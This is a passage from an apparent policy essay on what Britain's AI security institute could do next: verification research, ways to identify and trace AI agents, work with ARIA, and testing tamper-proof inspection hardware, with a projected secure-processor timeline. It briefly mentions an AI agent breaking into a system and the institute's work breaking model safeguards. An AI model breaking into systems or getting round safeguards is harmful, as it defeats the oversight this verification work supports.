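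Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that, after that episode, the British institute can no longer take its access for granted, so it should do more work that doesn't depend on it. Their suggestions include research on verification, in which people in the industry have already urged Britain to make a bold investment, and research on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions, which would help investigators find out whose agent had broken into a system. The institute would work with ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, helping to set the research priorities and lending its technical teams. They don't want the institute to become a research funder, because that could overstretch its staff.

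Of these proposals, this one would do the most to help an institute detect undeclared work. No one has yet seriously tried to break the devices that inspectors would need. The British institute has spent three years trying to break models' safeguards, and some of that experience should apply to testing a tamper-proof case or a network tap. Britain could also publish the designs, as it did with Inspect, so that American and Chinese engineers could take the devices apart before either government allowed the devices into a data centre.

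If Britain began work on a secure processor for existing chips in January 2027 and met Scher and Thiergart's estimated schedule, the processors would be in place between January 2029 and January 2030.
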